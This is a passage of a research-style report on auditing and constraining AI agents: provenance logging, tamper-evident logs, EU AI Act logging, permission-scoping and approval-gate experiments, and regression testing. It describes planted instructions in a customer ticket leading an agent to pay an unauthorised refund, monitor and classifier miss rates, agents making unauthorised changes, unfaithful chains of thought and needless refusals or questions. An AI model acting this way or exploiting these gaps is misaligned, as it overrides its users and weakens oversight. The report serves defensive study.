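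| Change record | No. 31: new model and email tool; test results attached; M. Ortiz approved the change on 9 March |
| Link | Hash of the preceding entry |

An ordinary payment log would hold the amount, the order and the time. With this entry, if refunds for broken mugs jump in mid-March, a reviewer can trace any of them to change record 31 and see whether Ortiz's tests included broken goods.

### Why a list of calls is not enough

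The cause of a bad refund may lie several steps or sessions earlier, but the table shows a refund as a single event. Shah and Kathrotia, who work at Google, trace many such failures to the harness, meaning all the code that runs between calls to the model. The harness moves information among four stores: the context, which is the text the model receives for its next step; the history of the session; the memory that lasts between sessions; and the outside environment of files and services. Shah and Kathrotia want a record of every transfer among these stores, and they distinguish eight kinds of transfer.

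| Transfer | What can go wrong | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Observation: a tool result or web page enters the context | The text contains planted instructions | Source, trust label and hash of each piece |
| Context assembly: rules, tool descriptions and memories enter the context | A security rule is mere advice, with no control behind it | Hashes of the rules and descriptions; which control enforces each rule |
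| Compaction: a summary replaces older text | The summary omits a user's restriction | Restrictions kept and dropped; a pointer to the full text |
| Memory write: the agent saves something for later | The agent saves a false or planted claim | Source, writer and result of any verification |
| Consolidation: software merges stored memories | A claim survives without the limits on its source | Source entries, their authority, and any withdrawn entries |
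| Action: the agent changes something outside | A side effect that nobody authorised | Call, inputs, approval and number of uses |
| Delegation: a task passes to another agent | Errors spread down the chain | Permissions and data passed on; the result returned |
| Rollback: the harness undoes recent steps | Part of the discarded state survives | Identifiers of each restored copy; effects already committed |

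"Rollback" here means undoing an agent's steps within a task, not returning to an earlier system version.

Some of these failures seem to be common, at least under test conditions. On ConPACT, a test suite that Shah and Kathrotia cite, programs that summarise older text kept only 17% of users' constraints on average. Most constraints were preserved when they were extracted separately and pinned in place. Zhan and colleagues found that consolidation dropped the limits on a source's authority in 48 of the 49 combinations of model and memory system they tested.

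For example, a stranger's ticket at the shop could contain the sentence "This shop refunds courier damage without a photo", which the agent saves to memory. A week later, in another session, the agent retrieves the sentence and pays 45 dollars on a claim that has no photo. The agent's final message to the customer is polite, and the list of calls contains an authorised refund under the limit. A reviewer can trace the supposed rule back to the stranger's ticket only through the records of the memory write and the later context assembly.

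The harness can use the same records while the agent is working. Many of the checks are simple comparisons that don't need a model, such as whether an approval has any uses left, whether a delegate holds only permissions that the delegating agent held, and whether the rule files match their recorded hashes. In the example, a check on the source label could prevent text in a customer's ticket from counting as shop policy.

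Compaction is harder to check because a good summary may rephrase a restriction. In Shah and Kathrotia's design, the harness extracts the user's restrictions before any untrusted text arrives. After each compaction, a model checks whether the summary still contains every restriction, and a fixed rule blocks or repairs the summary if one is missing. But the checking model reads untrusted text, so an attacker can try to manipulate it too.

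Incomplete records make run-time checks less accurate. Kekatos and colleagues, whose work Shah and Kathrotia cite, replayed existing agent logs through a program that monitors sequences of actions. The logs had no timestamps and rarely recorded approvals. The monitor caught most attacks but also flagged 29.3% of harmless runs, because the logs didn't show that someone had approved a risky step.

Shah and Kathrotia tested their own design on 240 scripted runs, half of them with a planted fault. A log of tool calls alone revealed 20 of the 120 faults. The full transfer records revealed 118, identified the step where each of those faults began, and produced no false alarms. Without the links from each piece of information to its source, the share of faults traced to the right step fell from 98.3% to 48.3%. These results probably overstate how well the design works, because the same two people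 chose the faults and the fields that reveal them. They acknowledge that the design still needs testing with live models in production.

### Actions, explanations and internals

People use the word "transparency" for records of an agent's actions, for the model's account of its reasons, and for the study of the model's internal calculations. A reviewer at the shop can rely a good deal on the records, very little on the model's account, and hardly at all on the study of its calculations.

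A well-protected record is strong evidence of which events happened and in what order. It does not establish that one event caused another, as Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge, so someone still has to interpret it. Kainan and Hershman warn that an entry with a valid digital signature may still be false or leave out something important. The signature shows only that a particular signer produced the entry and that nobody has altered it since.

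The model's account includes its chain of thought, which is the step-by-step reasoning that many models write before they act, and any answer it gives when asked later about what it did. Turpin and colleagues warned in 2023 that chains of thought can contain "unfaithful explanations". In 2026, Shah and Kathrotia still assume that a model may misreport what it read or why it acted, so in their design the harness, not the model, writes the records. They did not measure how often models misreport these things.

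Kainan and Hershman log the chain of thought, while Bindschaedler and colleagues deliberately leave it out because, they argue, it varies between models and versions, may contain private or proprietary material, and the supplier's contract may forbid customers to log it. If the shop does keep it, a reviewer can treat it as a lead to check. For example, if the agent wrote that it gave a refund because the customer sent a photo of the broken mug, the recorded inputs will show whether the ticket had a photo attached, but not whether the photo was the reason for the refund.

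Researchers who study a model's internals try to explain an output from the numbers and intermediate calculations that produced it. The shop cannot do this with a rented model because the supplier keeps both private. Ojewale and colleagues cite the limits of such methods on very large models as a reason to document the process around the model. Bindschaedler and colleagues do not record internals.

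A record that contains only text can miss internal state that affected a decision. Servers keep intermediate calculations from earlier in a session to avoid repeating them. Shah and Kathrotia describe an experiment in which Zhang and Yang discarded part of a session but left these calculations on the server. The leftover calculations changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 audited cases, even though the discarded text was no longer in the request. An operator that runs its own server can record which stored calculations were in use, but a customer of a hosted model usually has to record them as "unknown".

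### Costs and objections

A record detailed enough to pass the reconstruction test is also a second copy of customers' private data. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) notes that the log contains the data it aims to protect. Agent Flight Recorder reduces the exposure by logging only hashes and basic facts, such as the tool's name and the time. It stores the full content elsewhere, encrypted with a separate key for each event, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand receives only three keys.

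Erasure is harder because the recorder derives the individual keys from one key for the whole batch. If the shop deletes the key to Ana's ticket, anyone with the batch key can derive it again, so the shop would have to destroy or replace the batch key. Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim that this satisfies data-protection law, and they note that anyone who can compel the shop to hand over the batch key can read the entire batch. The log also records what staff do, including the minute at which Patel approved a refund. Ojewale and colleagues warn against using such logs to watch workers, and want access to the log to be recorded too.

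Text records need relatively little storage. Shah and Kathrotia estimate that a run of a thousand transfers, at about 512 bytes per entry, takes up half a megabyte, although a million such runs a day would produce half a terabyte. Agents that work by looking at a screen need much more storage, because a thousand screenshots can fill gigabytes and have to be saved, since nobody can fetch an old screen later.

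Finding the right entry matters as much as storing it. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted a failure in a plain log and searched the text for policy checks. Only one of the 79 matches was correct. A search on a dedicated field returned only the correct entry. They wrote the queries and planted the failures themselves, and compared their system with a bare log rather than a commercial product.

The operator may also have a motive to rewrite the log after an accident. The usual defence is a hash chain, in which each entry contains the hash of the one before it:

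*previous*(*i*) = *H*(entry *i* − 1)

Each entry in a hash-chained log stores the hash of the entry before it, so editing an old entry creates a mismatch with the hash stored in the next one. Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a log at ten positions, and the hash chain alone exposed the edits and deletions at nine of them. It missed those at the last entry because no later entry stored that entry's hash. Sealing the entries in batches of 100 exposed those changes too.

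An operator could still keep two complete, internally consistent logs and show them to different people. To prevent this, the recorder publishes one hash per batch on a public blockchain, a ledger that no single party can alter. This costs an estimated $2.30 per 100,000 events on a cheap network. The designers say that storage that prevents overwriting is enough for internal audits.

These protections cover only what reaches the recorder. If an agent bypasses the gateway, its action leaves no entry and the chain still looks intact. Once an attacker controls the machine, new entries are worthless as evidence, although older ones remain verifiable.

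How long to keep the records depends partly on the agent's memory. Shah and Kathrotia say that if a saved memory remains in use, the part of the session it came from must remain available too. A shop that deletes tickets after 90 days would have to delete the memories drawn from them or lose track of where those memories came from. A change record should be kept for at least as long as anyone can dispute an action by the version it describes.

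Some of the records a reviewer needs belong to suppliers. Ojewale and colleagues propose that a supplier publish a signed pointer to its own log entry, with version identifiers and hashes, and keep the contents private. The customer's auditor could later confirm that the two logs match. This depends on the supplier's cooperation, and Stein and Dunlop observed in *Safe beyond sale* (2024) that competition and privacy concerns make companies that host models reluctant to disclose even who uses those models. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) adds that no single log captures the complete decision when agents from several companies share a task.

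### The logging duty in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act will require logging for "high-risk" systems, which include software for hiring or credit scoring and safety components of certain regulated products. Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, these systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime. The refund agent would probably not count as high-risk.

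The logs must cover events relevant to monitoring the system after sale and in use, and to identifying situations that may create a risk or a "substantial modification". The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The duty applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act and from 2 August 2028 to regulated products, under the amended timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*. Article 19 sets a minimum retention period of six months, according to *Right to History* (2026). A shop that kept its logs only that long might delete the evidence just before receiving the complaint described at the start of this section.

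Article 12 lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. These logs must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. For all other high-risk systems, the article requires traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose" without specifying fields. It does not mention a version identifier, a grant or an approval. It also does not require protection against tampering, although *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes regulators and standards bodies as converging on tamper-evident records.

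A provider could therefore keep logs that satisfy the wording but fail the reconstruction test. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) similarly argues that a bare log may meet part of the recording duty but still be inadequate for the human oversight that Article 14 requires. The required level of detail is also unsettled. In *Article 14 at runtime*, a post on a forum hosted by the Commission, the developer of a logging tool asks whether assessors want records per action, per session or per day, and calls this the largest uncertainty among organisations that use such systems. *Right to History* raises a different problem with Article 12, which presupposes a provider who controls the log. Someone who runs an agent on a personal computer is provider, user and overseer at once.

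Technical standards may fill some of these gaps. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft European standard on logging, went out for comment in May 2026. An international draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), defines common requirements and an information model for logging events in AI systems. Neither was final in early June 2026 (Smith, *Two standards, one architecture*, 2026). Until a final standard settles what level of traceability is "appropriate", each provider has to judge for itself.

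## Experiments on permission limits and human approval

A permission limit can fail by allowing a harmful action or by blocking a useful one. Experiments have to count both errors, because an agent with no permissions would do no harm but also no useful work. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that researchers have no agreed way to score least privilege for agents, and recommends measuring wrongful refusals, delay and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented. Most of the experiments below measure only some of these, and many were run by the people who built the system being tested.

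### Task-based limits at an invented company

Noyan's design sets a fixed limit on each department's permissions, then narrows it for each task with a classifier that predicts from the task's description which of 15 permissions are needed. The third layer is a short list of prohibited combinations. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* evaluates all three layers using Noyan's 600 synthetic tasks, 500 to train the classifier and 100 to test it.

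The main measure is the share of an agent's exposure that the limits remove. Each permission has a weight of 3, 2 or 1, depending on its risk. Four permissions have weight 3, eight have weight 2 and three have weight 1, so an agent that holds all of them has an exposure of 12 + 16 + 3 = 31. For each task,

*exposure removed* = total weight of the permissions withheld ÷ 31

On average, the department ceilings alone withheld a weight of 8.65, or 27.9%. With the classifier added, the figure rose to 26.15, or 84.4%.

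The classifier also withheld needed permissions in 21% of the test tasks on its own, and in 23% when combined with the ceilings. Before the experiment, Noyan had committed to two conditions for real use. Fewer than 10% of tasks could lose a needed permission, and precision (the share of granted permissions that the tasks needed) had to be at least 0.90. No setting met both. Based on the sample of 100 tasks, a standard calculation puts the classifier's true rate of withholding needed permissions between about 14% and 30%, which is above the 10% limit.

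The exposure score improves with every refusal, including wrong ones. The classifier alone removed 84.2% of exposure, and adding the ceilings raised this to 84.4% only by denying two tasks a permission they needed. Noyan points this out and warns against reading the score without the count of blocked tasks.

An operator can trade one error for the other by setting how high the classifier's confidence in a permission, scored from 0 to 1, must be before the agent gets it. Noyan recommends a threshold of 0.8 for high-risk permissions, 0.6 for medium-risk and 0.4 for low-risk. Noyan ran the same test with Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model from the AI developer Anthropic, giving it six worked examples instead of training it.

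| Classifier and setting | Average weight granted in excess | Tasks that lost a needed permission | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noyan's, strictest | 0.42 | 27% | 0.941 |
| Noyan's, recommended | 0.53 | 21% | 0.915 |
| Noyan's, loosest | 0.97 | 16% | 0.832 |
| Haiku 4.5, strictest | 0.67 | 22% | 0.895 |
| Haiku 4.5, same thresholds as recommended | 0.91 | 14% | 0.865 |
| Haiku 4.5, loosest | 2.88 | 10% | 0.697 |

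Haiku blocked fewer tasks but granted more permissions than it should have. Loosening it as far as possible unblocked four more tasks in every hundred but tripled the excess permissions. Noyan argues that a security gate should lean towards refusal, since an extra permission helps an attacker while a missing one only stops work. But stopping work also affects security, because complaints about it push people to loosen the rules.

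Some of the error comes from how the permissions are defined. One permission, reading the database, accounted for 34% of the weighted excess at the recommended setting. In a real company, that permission might cover both a public price list and customers' payment details, and no classifier could then grant access to one without the other. When Noyan replaced the classifier's decision on external email with a fixed list, precision rose to 0.940 and the share of blocked tasks fell from 21% to 18%. The remaining wrongful refusals were spread across twelve permissions, so no similar fix would bring them under 10%.

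The prohibited combinations made no difference while the classifier was working. To see whether they would help if it failed, Noyan applied them directly to the department ceilings. In three departments they removed 11.5% to 13.6% of the ceiling's weight and blocked 6% to 31% of legitimate tasks. Of the 57 tasks blocked, 56 would not have used both halves of the prohibited pair. A gateway that blocks only when the agent attempts the second half, as Muruaga's does, should allow those tasks, but Noyan did not test one.

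All 600 tasks were honest requests, so the 84.4% measures how much authority the agent lacks in ordinary use, not the share of attacks the design would stop. Noyan concedes that the classifier will grant too much authority if an attacker can influence the task description. The training and test tasks came from the same six departments, so the experiment can't show how the classifier would handle a new department.

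### Tests with planted attacks

In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) tested their permission limits against attacks. Like Conseca, Progent has a language model write rules that an ordinary program enforces. The model also revises the rules as the agent learns more, and the program can require approval for any revision that would widen the agent's permissions. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent carries out everyday tasks while some of the data it reads contains planted instructions, Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0%. The agent completed about as many of its legitimate tasks as it did without a defence. On a second benchmark, ASB, attack success fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded there involved an attacker's tool whose name and description closely resembled those of a legitimate one.

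These figures come from a deliberately pessimistic set-up that approved every request to widen the rules. Only 6% of revisions were such requests. No AgentDojo attack succeeded when a person reviewed the initial rules and each request to widen them, but that result depends on the reviewer reading what is on the screen.

Muruaga later compared Progent with Muruaga's own gateway on AgentDojo, with the same model and hand-written policies. No attack succeeded against either. Under attack, the agent completed 59.7% of banking tasks and 88.5% of office tasks with Progent, and 58.8% and 86.7% with Muruaga's gateway. Banking completion was lower with both designs, so the choice between them does not explain the gap. AgentDojo's scoring also misses some bad behaviour. In runs without a defence, the agent sometimes made the planted call before it had the data the attacker wanted, and the benchmark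 did not count this as a successful attack.

Excess authority can also come from the packages an operator installs. In *SkillScope*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined reusable agent skills for actions that go beyond the user's request. One skill for tracking work sessions, for example, also sent its report to an outside account. Their tool found such excess actions in 6,590 of 68,312 public skills, and a manual check confirmed about 94% of a sample of these findings.

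The tool then rewrites a skill so that the excessive action runs only when a task calls for it. In 95 skills, this reduced the cases of excessive action from 472 to 54. All 249 legitimate tasks were still completed, compared with 144 when the researchers deleted the offending actions. This is good evidence that a limit can depend on the task without preventing much useful work. But the test included only skills in which the tool had detected a problem, and the tool had missed five of the 100 problem skills in the original sample. Some of the new limits are also written instructions, which the model occasionally failed to follow.

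| Design | Test | Harm or exposure | Legitimate work | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noyan's ceilings and classifier | 100 synthetic office tasks, no attacks | 84.4% of weighted exposure removed | 77% of tasks kept every permission they needed | About 14 minutes of training on one graphics processor |
| Progent | AgentDojo | Attack success fell from 39.9% to 1.0% | About the same as without a defence | 6% of rule changes need approval |
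| Progent | ASB | Attack success fell from 70.3% to 3.9% | About the same as without a defence | Not reported separately |
| Muruaga's gateway | AgentDojo, hand-written policies | No attack succeeded | 58.8% of banking tasks and 86.7% of office tasks completed under attack | Someone must write the policies |
| SkillScope | 95 skills with known excesses | Excessive actions fell by 88.56% | 249 of 249 tasks completed | About 46,700 tokens (units of text that a model processes) per skill |

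The rows do not form a ranking, because each test has its own tasks and definition of harm. Shi and colleagues also describe CaMeL, a design that stops untrusted data from changing the agent's planned sequence of steps. They say it requires changes inside the agent and makes the agent less useful, but they left it out of their benchmark comparison, so they don't quantify this criticism. MiniScope's penalties create a different scoring problem. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* notes that MiniScope's designers don't discuss whether the set with the lowest penalty is unique, and if two sets tie, whoever builds the benchmark has to decide which one counts as correct.

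Task completion is also an incomplete measure of useful work. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) examined 1,477 runs in which an agent achieved the user's goal on an unambiguous task. In 60 of them (4.1%), involving 10 of the 11 models tested, the agent also made a change nobody had authorised. A benchmark that checked only whether the agent achieved the goal would have counted all 60 as successes.

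### What people do with an approval prompt

Many designs have a person review risky actions, and Progent's best result relied on human review. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on how well people do this. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask the user to approve each command or, in "auto mode", let a model-based classifier decide.

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Approving the command did no harm because only the displayed text had changed. Anthropic then had the classifier judge the same commands.

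| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Human testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the classifier blocked 89%. Human review added almost nothing, since the testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. However, the testers had already answered many other prompts. Someone who saw only the few commands that a classifier could not resolve might pay more attention, but the experiment did not test this.

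The testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, falling from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed level. Fatigue or habit is the obvious explanation, and it fits the high approval rates Anthropic sees in real use. But the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked quickly from the start. Anthropic does not say whether it randomized the position of the dangerous prompt, which would help distinguish between these explanations.

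Anthropic was testing its own product and published the result to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The testers had nothing to lose in an artificial workspace, and a programmer guarding a real customer database might read more carefully. But unlike ordinary users, the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. Every danger was obvious, so the study does not measure judgement in difficult cases. Anthropic also does not report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier refused in this experiment, which matters because a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

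The finding about people is still hard to dismiss. A designer who relies on human approval for every step needs a reason to expect reviewers to do much better than 13.6%, and asking them more often is unlikely to improve their performance.

### Why the same check scores 89% and 19%

In an independent test of auto mode four months earlier, described in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks. Auto mode failed to stop 81% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. The researchers attribute the large difference from Anthropic's figures to the different workload and do not consider the results contradictory.

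The August experiment tested whether a reviewer notices a plainly dangerous command. Ji and colleagues instead wrote tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the request left open how far the agent could go, how much damage an action might do, or how risky it was. The correct answer depended on what the user had consented to. At the shop, a refund of 5,000 dollars for a broken mug would be plainly dangerous. If a manager told the agent to "clear the courier complaints", it would be much less clear whether she had authorised refunds for customers who sent no photo.

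Anthropic's earlier tests suggest that its classifier is weak at judging consent. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* examined dangerous actions that the classifier had allowed. In most cases, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. Tasks built around unclear consent would probably produce many more of these errors than tasks with obvious dangers.

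The published miss rates for auto mode vary widely with the actions tested:

| Test | Dangerous actions | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, earlier | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside | 5.7% |
| Anthropic, earlier | 52 real actions by agents that exceeded their instructions | 17% |
| Ji and colleagues, April 2026 | Unauthorised actions in 128 ambiguous tasks | 81% |
| Apollo Research for Anthropic, 2026 | Synthetic attacks, after improvements to the classifier | 7% |
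| Anthropic, August 2026 | 1,053 plainly dangerous commands | 11% |

The classifier changed between some of these tests, which may explain part of the variation. The figures don't measure the chance that an ordinary session ends in harm, because that also depends on how often an agent attempts something dangerous, and every test in the table starts from actions chosen because they were dangerous. The 17% comes from only 52 actions, and another sample of that size could easily have given 10% or 30%.

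Benchmarks also tend to leave out ambiguous cases. ToolPrivBench scores agents on whether they choose a more powerful tool than a task requires. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* reports that the benchmark's reviewers discarded scenarios in which the difference in privilege was ambiguous. This makes the scoring more reliable, but a good score is little evidence of how an agent would handle the cases that Ji and colleagues tested. To decide whether people or classifiers should handle such cases, an operator would need to compare them on the same ambiguous tasks, and the August experiment compared them only on obvious ones.

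### Fixed limits or a model's judgement

An operator must choose how much to rely on fixed limits outside the model and how much on a second model that judges each action. A fixed limit applies the same way every time, a reviewer can read it in advance, and a planted message cannot change it. Shi and colleagues could guarantee with hand-written rules that none of ASB's attacks would succeed. But fixed limits are blunt. Plain deletion in SkillScope lost 105 tasks, and Noyan's pair rules blocked 57. Sharma and Grossman also write of their own framework that access control can ensure only that an action is permitted, not that it is the correct one.

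A model-based check can take the user's request into account and let most ordinary work through. In Anthropic's earlier evaluation, auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by the company's employees. It uses a fast first stage that flags calls readily and a slower second stage that rechecks the flagged ones. The first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of the ordinary calls and missed 6.6% of the 52 dangerous actions. The second stage removed nearly all the false alarms but raised the miss rate to 17%. So with every action, the operator of a model-based check faces the same trade-off as Noyan.

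Some wrongful refusals are more disruptive than others. When auto mode blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer route, and auto mode escalates to a person only after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session. A task that starts without a credential it needs may fail. A refusal rate of 0.4% of calls therefore can't be compared directly with one of 21% of tasks, especially since a single task may contain hundreds of calls.

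A third option is for the agent to ask the user, but agents sometimes ask needlessly. *Task Success Is Not Enough* counted the runs in which an agent faced a perfectly clear task, changed nothing and ended with a question. The share ranged from 2.6% for Google's Gemini 3 Flash to 17.3% for its larger Gemini 3.1 Pro. Needless questions also add to the number of prompts users see, and a stream of prompts made the testers in Anthropic's study less attentive.

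In practice, both approaches combine fixed rules with a model's judgment. Noyan's fixed ceilings removed 27.9% of the exposure, and a model's predictions accounted for nearly all the rest. A language model writes Progent's rules, and an ordinary program enforces them. Any errors the model makes are therefore in the rules, which a person can inspect before the system acts. Anthropic has added categories, such as sending secrets to an outside service, that its classifier is designed never to approve. It still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

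Direct comparisons of fixed policies and model-based checks are scarce. Shi and colleagues ran three model-based detectors on AgentDojo and found them ineffective, with many false positives and false negatives. But those detectors look for planted instructions in text and don't judge whether an action fits the user's request. Until someone tests a fixed policy and an action-level check on the same tasks, the safest reading is that each suits a different kind of decision. The shop can write down its refund limit and its rule for email addresses, so it should enforce both with ordinary code. Deciding whether a vague complaint amounts to a refund request takes interpretation, so a model-based check is reasonable there, especially if the alternative is a manager who has already answered dozens of approval prompts that afternoon.

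### Whether a limit that suits one version suits the next

Each of these experiments tested a limit with a particular model, set of tools and set of tasks, and there is little evidence on whether the results would hold if any of these changed.

How much a permission limit helps depends heavily on the model. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, Progent prevented attacks that would otherwise have succeeded 39.9% of the time. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, only 6.8% of attacks succeeded without Progent, and 0.5% succeeded with it. A test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs in 2026 shows the same pattern with newer models. Only 0.09% of attempts to hijack agents with planted instructions succeeded against the latest Claude models with no permission checks, so auto mode had little left to prevent. In 720 attempts against three recent Claude models in auto mode, none succeeded. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6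 Sol, automatic review reduced the success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%. The attacks had been tuned on an older Claude model, and Anthropic notes that OpenAI had since released a new version of its review feature that could change the result.

An update that lowers a check's overall miss rate can also make it miss attacks it used to catch. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode for Anthropic by attacking it, and Anthropic then strengthened the classifier. On new attacks unseen by Anthropic, the stronger version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those it had caught. The overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, but an operator whose main risk lay in the newly missed attacks would be worse off after the update.

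The supplier of a rented classifier can also update it without notice, and Noyan notes that such an update could shift Haiku's balance between excess and missing permissions. A company can avoid this problem by storing the classifier's weights itself, but the classifier will still be out of date when the company adds a department or the agent starts solving tasks in a new way.

The most encouraging evidence comes from Wu and colleagues, who ran their rewritten skills, unedited, in four commercial agent products. The number of excessive actions fell from 279 to between 27 and 38, so limits written once carried over to other systems. However, the experiment covered different products at one time, not successive versions of the same product. A new version of a skill would need a new analysis.

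Even in a simple comparison between model versions, it is hard to keep the other conditions the same. *Permission Denied* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents in restricted environments, froze the version of Claude Code it used so that every Claude model would face the same conditions. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, the frozen version could not run it. The researchers tested the new model with a later release, disclosed the exception, and did not repeat the earlier runs because of the expense. Operators will often face the same problem, because a supplier's new model may come with new supporting software.

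A permission limit can become too narrow or too broad when an agent changes. Version 2 of the refund agent might try to check a customer's past refunds before paying and fail because its grant covers only the past year's orders. Or it might stop writing notes on tickets but keep the permission to write them. The second problem would go unnoticed in a review of refused calls. *CreepScope* (2026) makes a related distinction between authorising each call correctly and maintaining least privilege over a system's whole life. To catch both problems, the shop could keep the grant unchanged, run the old and new versions on the same past tickets, and compare which tasks fail, which permissions go unused and which harmful calls get through.

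## Experiments and statistics for testing each change

Running the old and new versions on the same past tickets is one step in a longer cycle. For a single change, the cycle goes like this:

1. The team freezes the new version and runs it on a fixed set of test cases.
2. It compares the results with the old version's, case by case.
3. The new version processes a copy of live traffic with its actions switched off.
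4. A small share of users gets the new version.
5. The team measures both versions in use.
6. If a measurement crosses a threshold that the team set beforehand, the old version comes back.
7. Each failure found along the way becomes a new test case.

*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) sets out a similar sequence for agents that modify themselves. It adds a rule, which any team could use, that a new version edited during its trial normally counts as a new candidate. Without this rule, the shop could test one version and release another.

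### What an unchanged average hides

Suppose the shop keeps 1,000 past tickets for which staff have agreed the right outcome. Version 1 of the refund agent handles 900 of them correctly, and so does version 2. The average shows no difference, but sorting the tickets by how each version did shows a large one:

| | Version 2 passes | Version 2 fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 passes | 860 | 40 | 900 |
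| Version 1 fails | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Forty customers who would have got the right answer from version 1 now get the wrong one, and the 40 improvements elsewhere do nothing for them. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, call each such case a "negative flip" and measure

*negative flip rate* = P(new version wrong | old version right)

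For the shop, this is 40 ÷ 900, or 4.4%.

Using the same tickets for both versions also makes the comparison more sensitive, because only the tickets on which the versions disagree can show which is better. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) adapts a test that the statistician McNemar published in 1947. Let *b* be the number of tickets that newly fail and *c* the number that newly pass. If the versions are equally accurate, *b* behaves like the number of heads in *b* + *c* tosses of a fair coin.

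Suppose that, out of 1,000 tickets, 50 newly failed and 30 newly passed, so accuracy fell from 90% to 88%. If each of those 80 tickets had been equally likely to go either way, 50 or more would have newly failed only about 2% of the time. A test that ignored the pairing and compared 900 successes with 880 would give a probability of about 8%, and the shop might dismiss the drop as bad luck. Across 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard, *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that pairing reduced the number of cases needed by a median factor of 2.15.

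If an update turns 40 correct answers wrong and 40 wrong answers correct, McNemar's test detects no difference because overall accuracy has not changed. Someone still has to read the 40 new failures and look for what they have in common.

Some of those failures will be due to chance. Kübler and colleagues at Amazon reran an unchanged Llama model from Meta on about 25,000 benchmark questions, and 1.3% of its answers switched between right and wrong. Changing the hardware or serving software, which in theory makes no difference, raised this to as much as 2.8%, because small rounding errors add up. The number of switched answers is therefore not enough to show that a model has got worse. Two compressed versions of the model switched on 8.7% and 9.0% of questions, but only the second had clearly lost accuracy, by 0.8 percentage points.

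Kübler and colleagues used more than 20,000 questions to detect a drop of just 0.3 points in a larger model. The shop's 1,000 tickets are too few to detect such a small drop reliably. Kübler and colleagues' rule raises an alarm if any of three related tests does, so in theory it could produce false alarms up to 15% of the time instead of 5%.

### Regressions after real updates

The best evidence on model replacements comes from Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*. They studied models that grade the relevance of search results from 0 to 3, using human grades as the correct answers. They kept the prompts fixed and swapped in successive releases from four model families.

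Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, asked each model 2,000 exam-style questions, ten times each. A question counted as reliably changed if its pass rate moved by more than the measured noise.

| Update | Source | Average accuracy | Newly or reliably worse, share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | Yu and colleagues | Fell by about 21 points | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash | Yu and colleagues | Almost unchanged | 2.3% |
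| Llama 3 to 3.1 | Yu and colleagues | Rose by about 15 points | 6.7% |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | Cacioli | Rose by 1.6 points | 10.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3 | Cacioli | Rose by 2.8 points | 12.7% |

Yu and colleagues' percentages must be shares of all grades, although they describe them as shares of the old model's correct grades. GPT-4o Mini graded about 58% of results correctly, and losing 28% of those would lower accuracy by only 16 points, but accuracy fell by 21. After this update, the new model therefore misgraded roughly half of the results that the old model had graded correctly.

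The effect of the update to GPT-5 Mini depended on the prompt. With a second prompt, which grades each passage against a list of questions, accuracy rose from 39% to 45% on one of the two collections. The first prompt had suited the old model. An operator who replaces a model is therefore testing the model and prompt together, and may need to rewrite the prompt before the new model is useful.

Cacioli's counts need more caution because the paper gives two different totals for the Llama questions that got worse, 206 and 270, and the losses for Qwen were no larger than random shuffling of the version labels could produce. The study makes it plausible that a small average improvement can hide gains and losses of similar size, but the exact rates are uncertain. It also compared these results with ordinary testing, in which each model answers once. Ordinary testing missed 42% of the questions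 that had reliably changed, and a quarter of the changes it flagged were noise. Cacioli estimates that three runs per question are enough for fairly dependable results.

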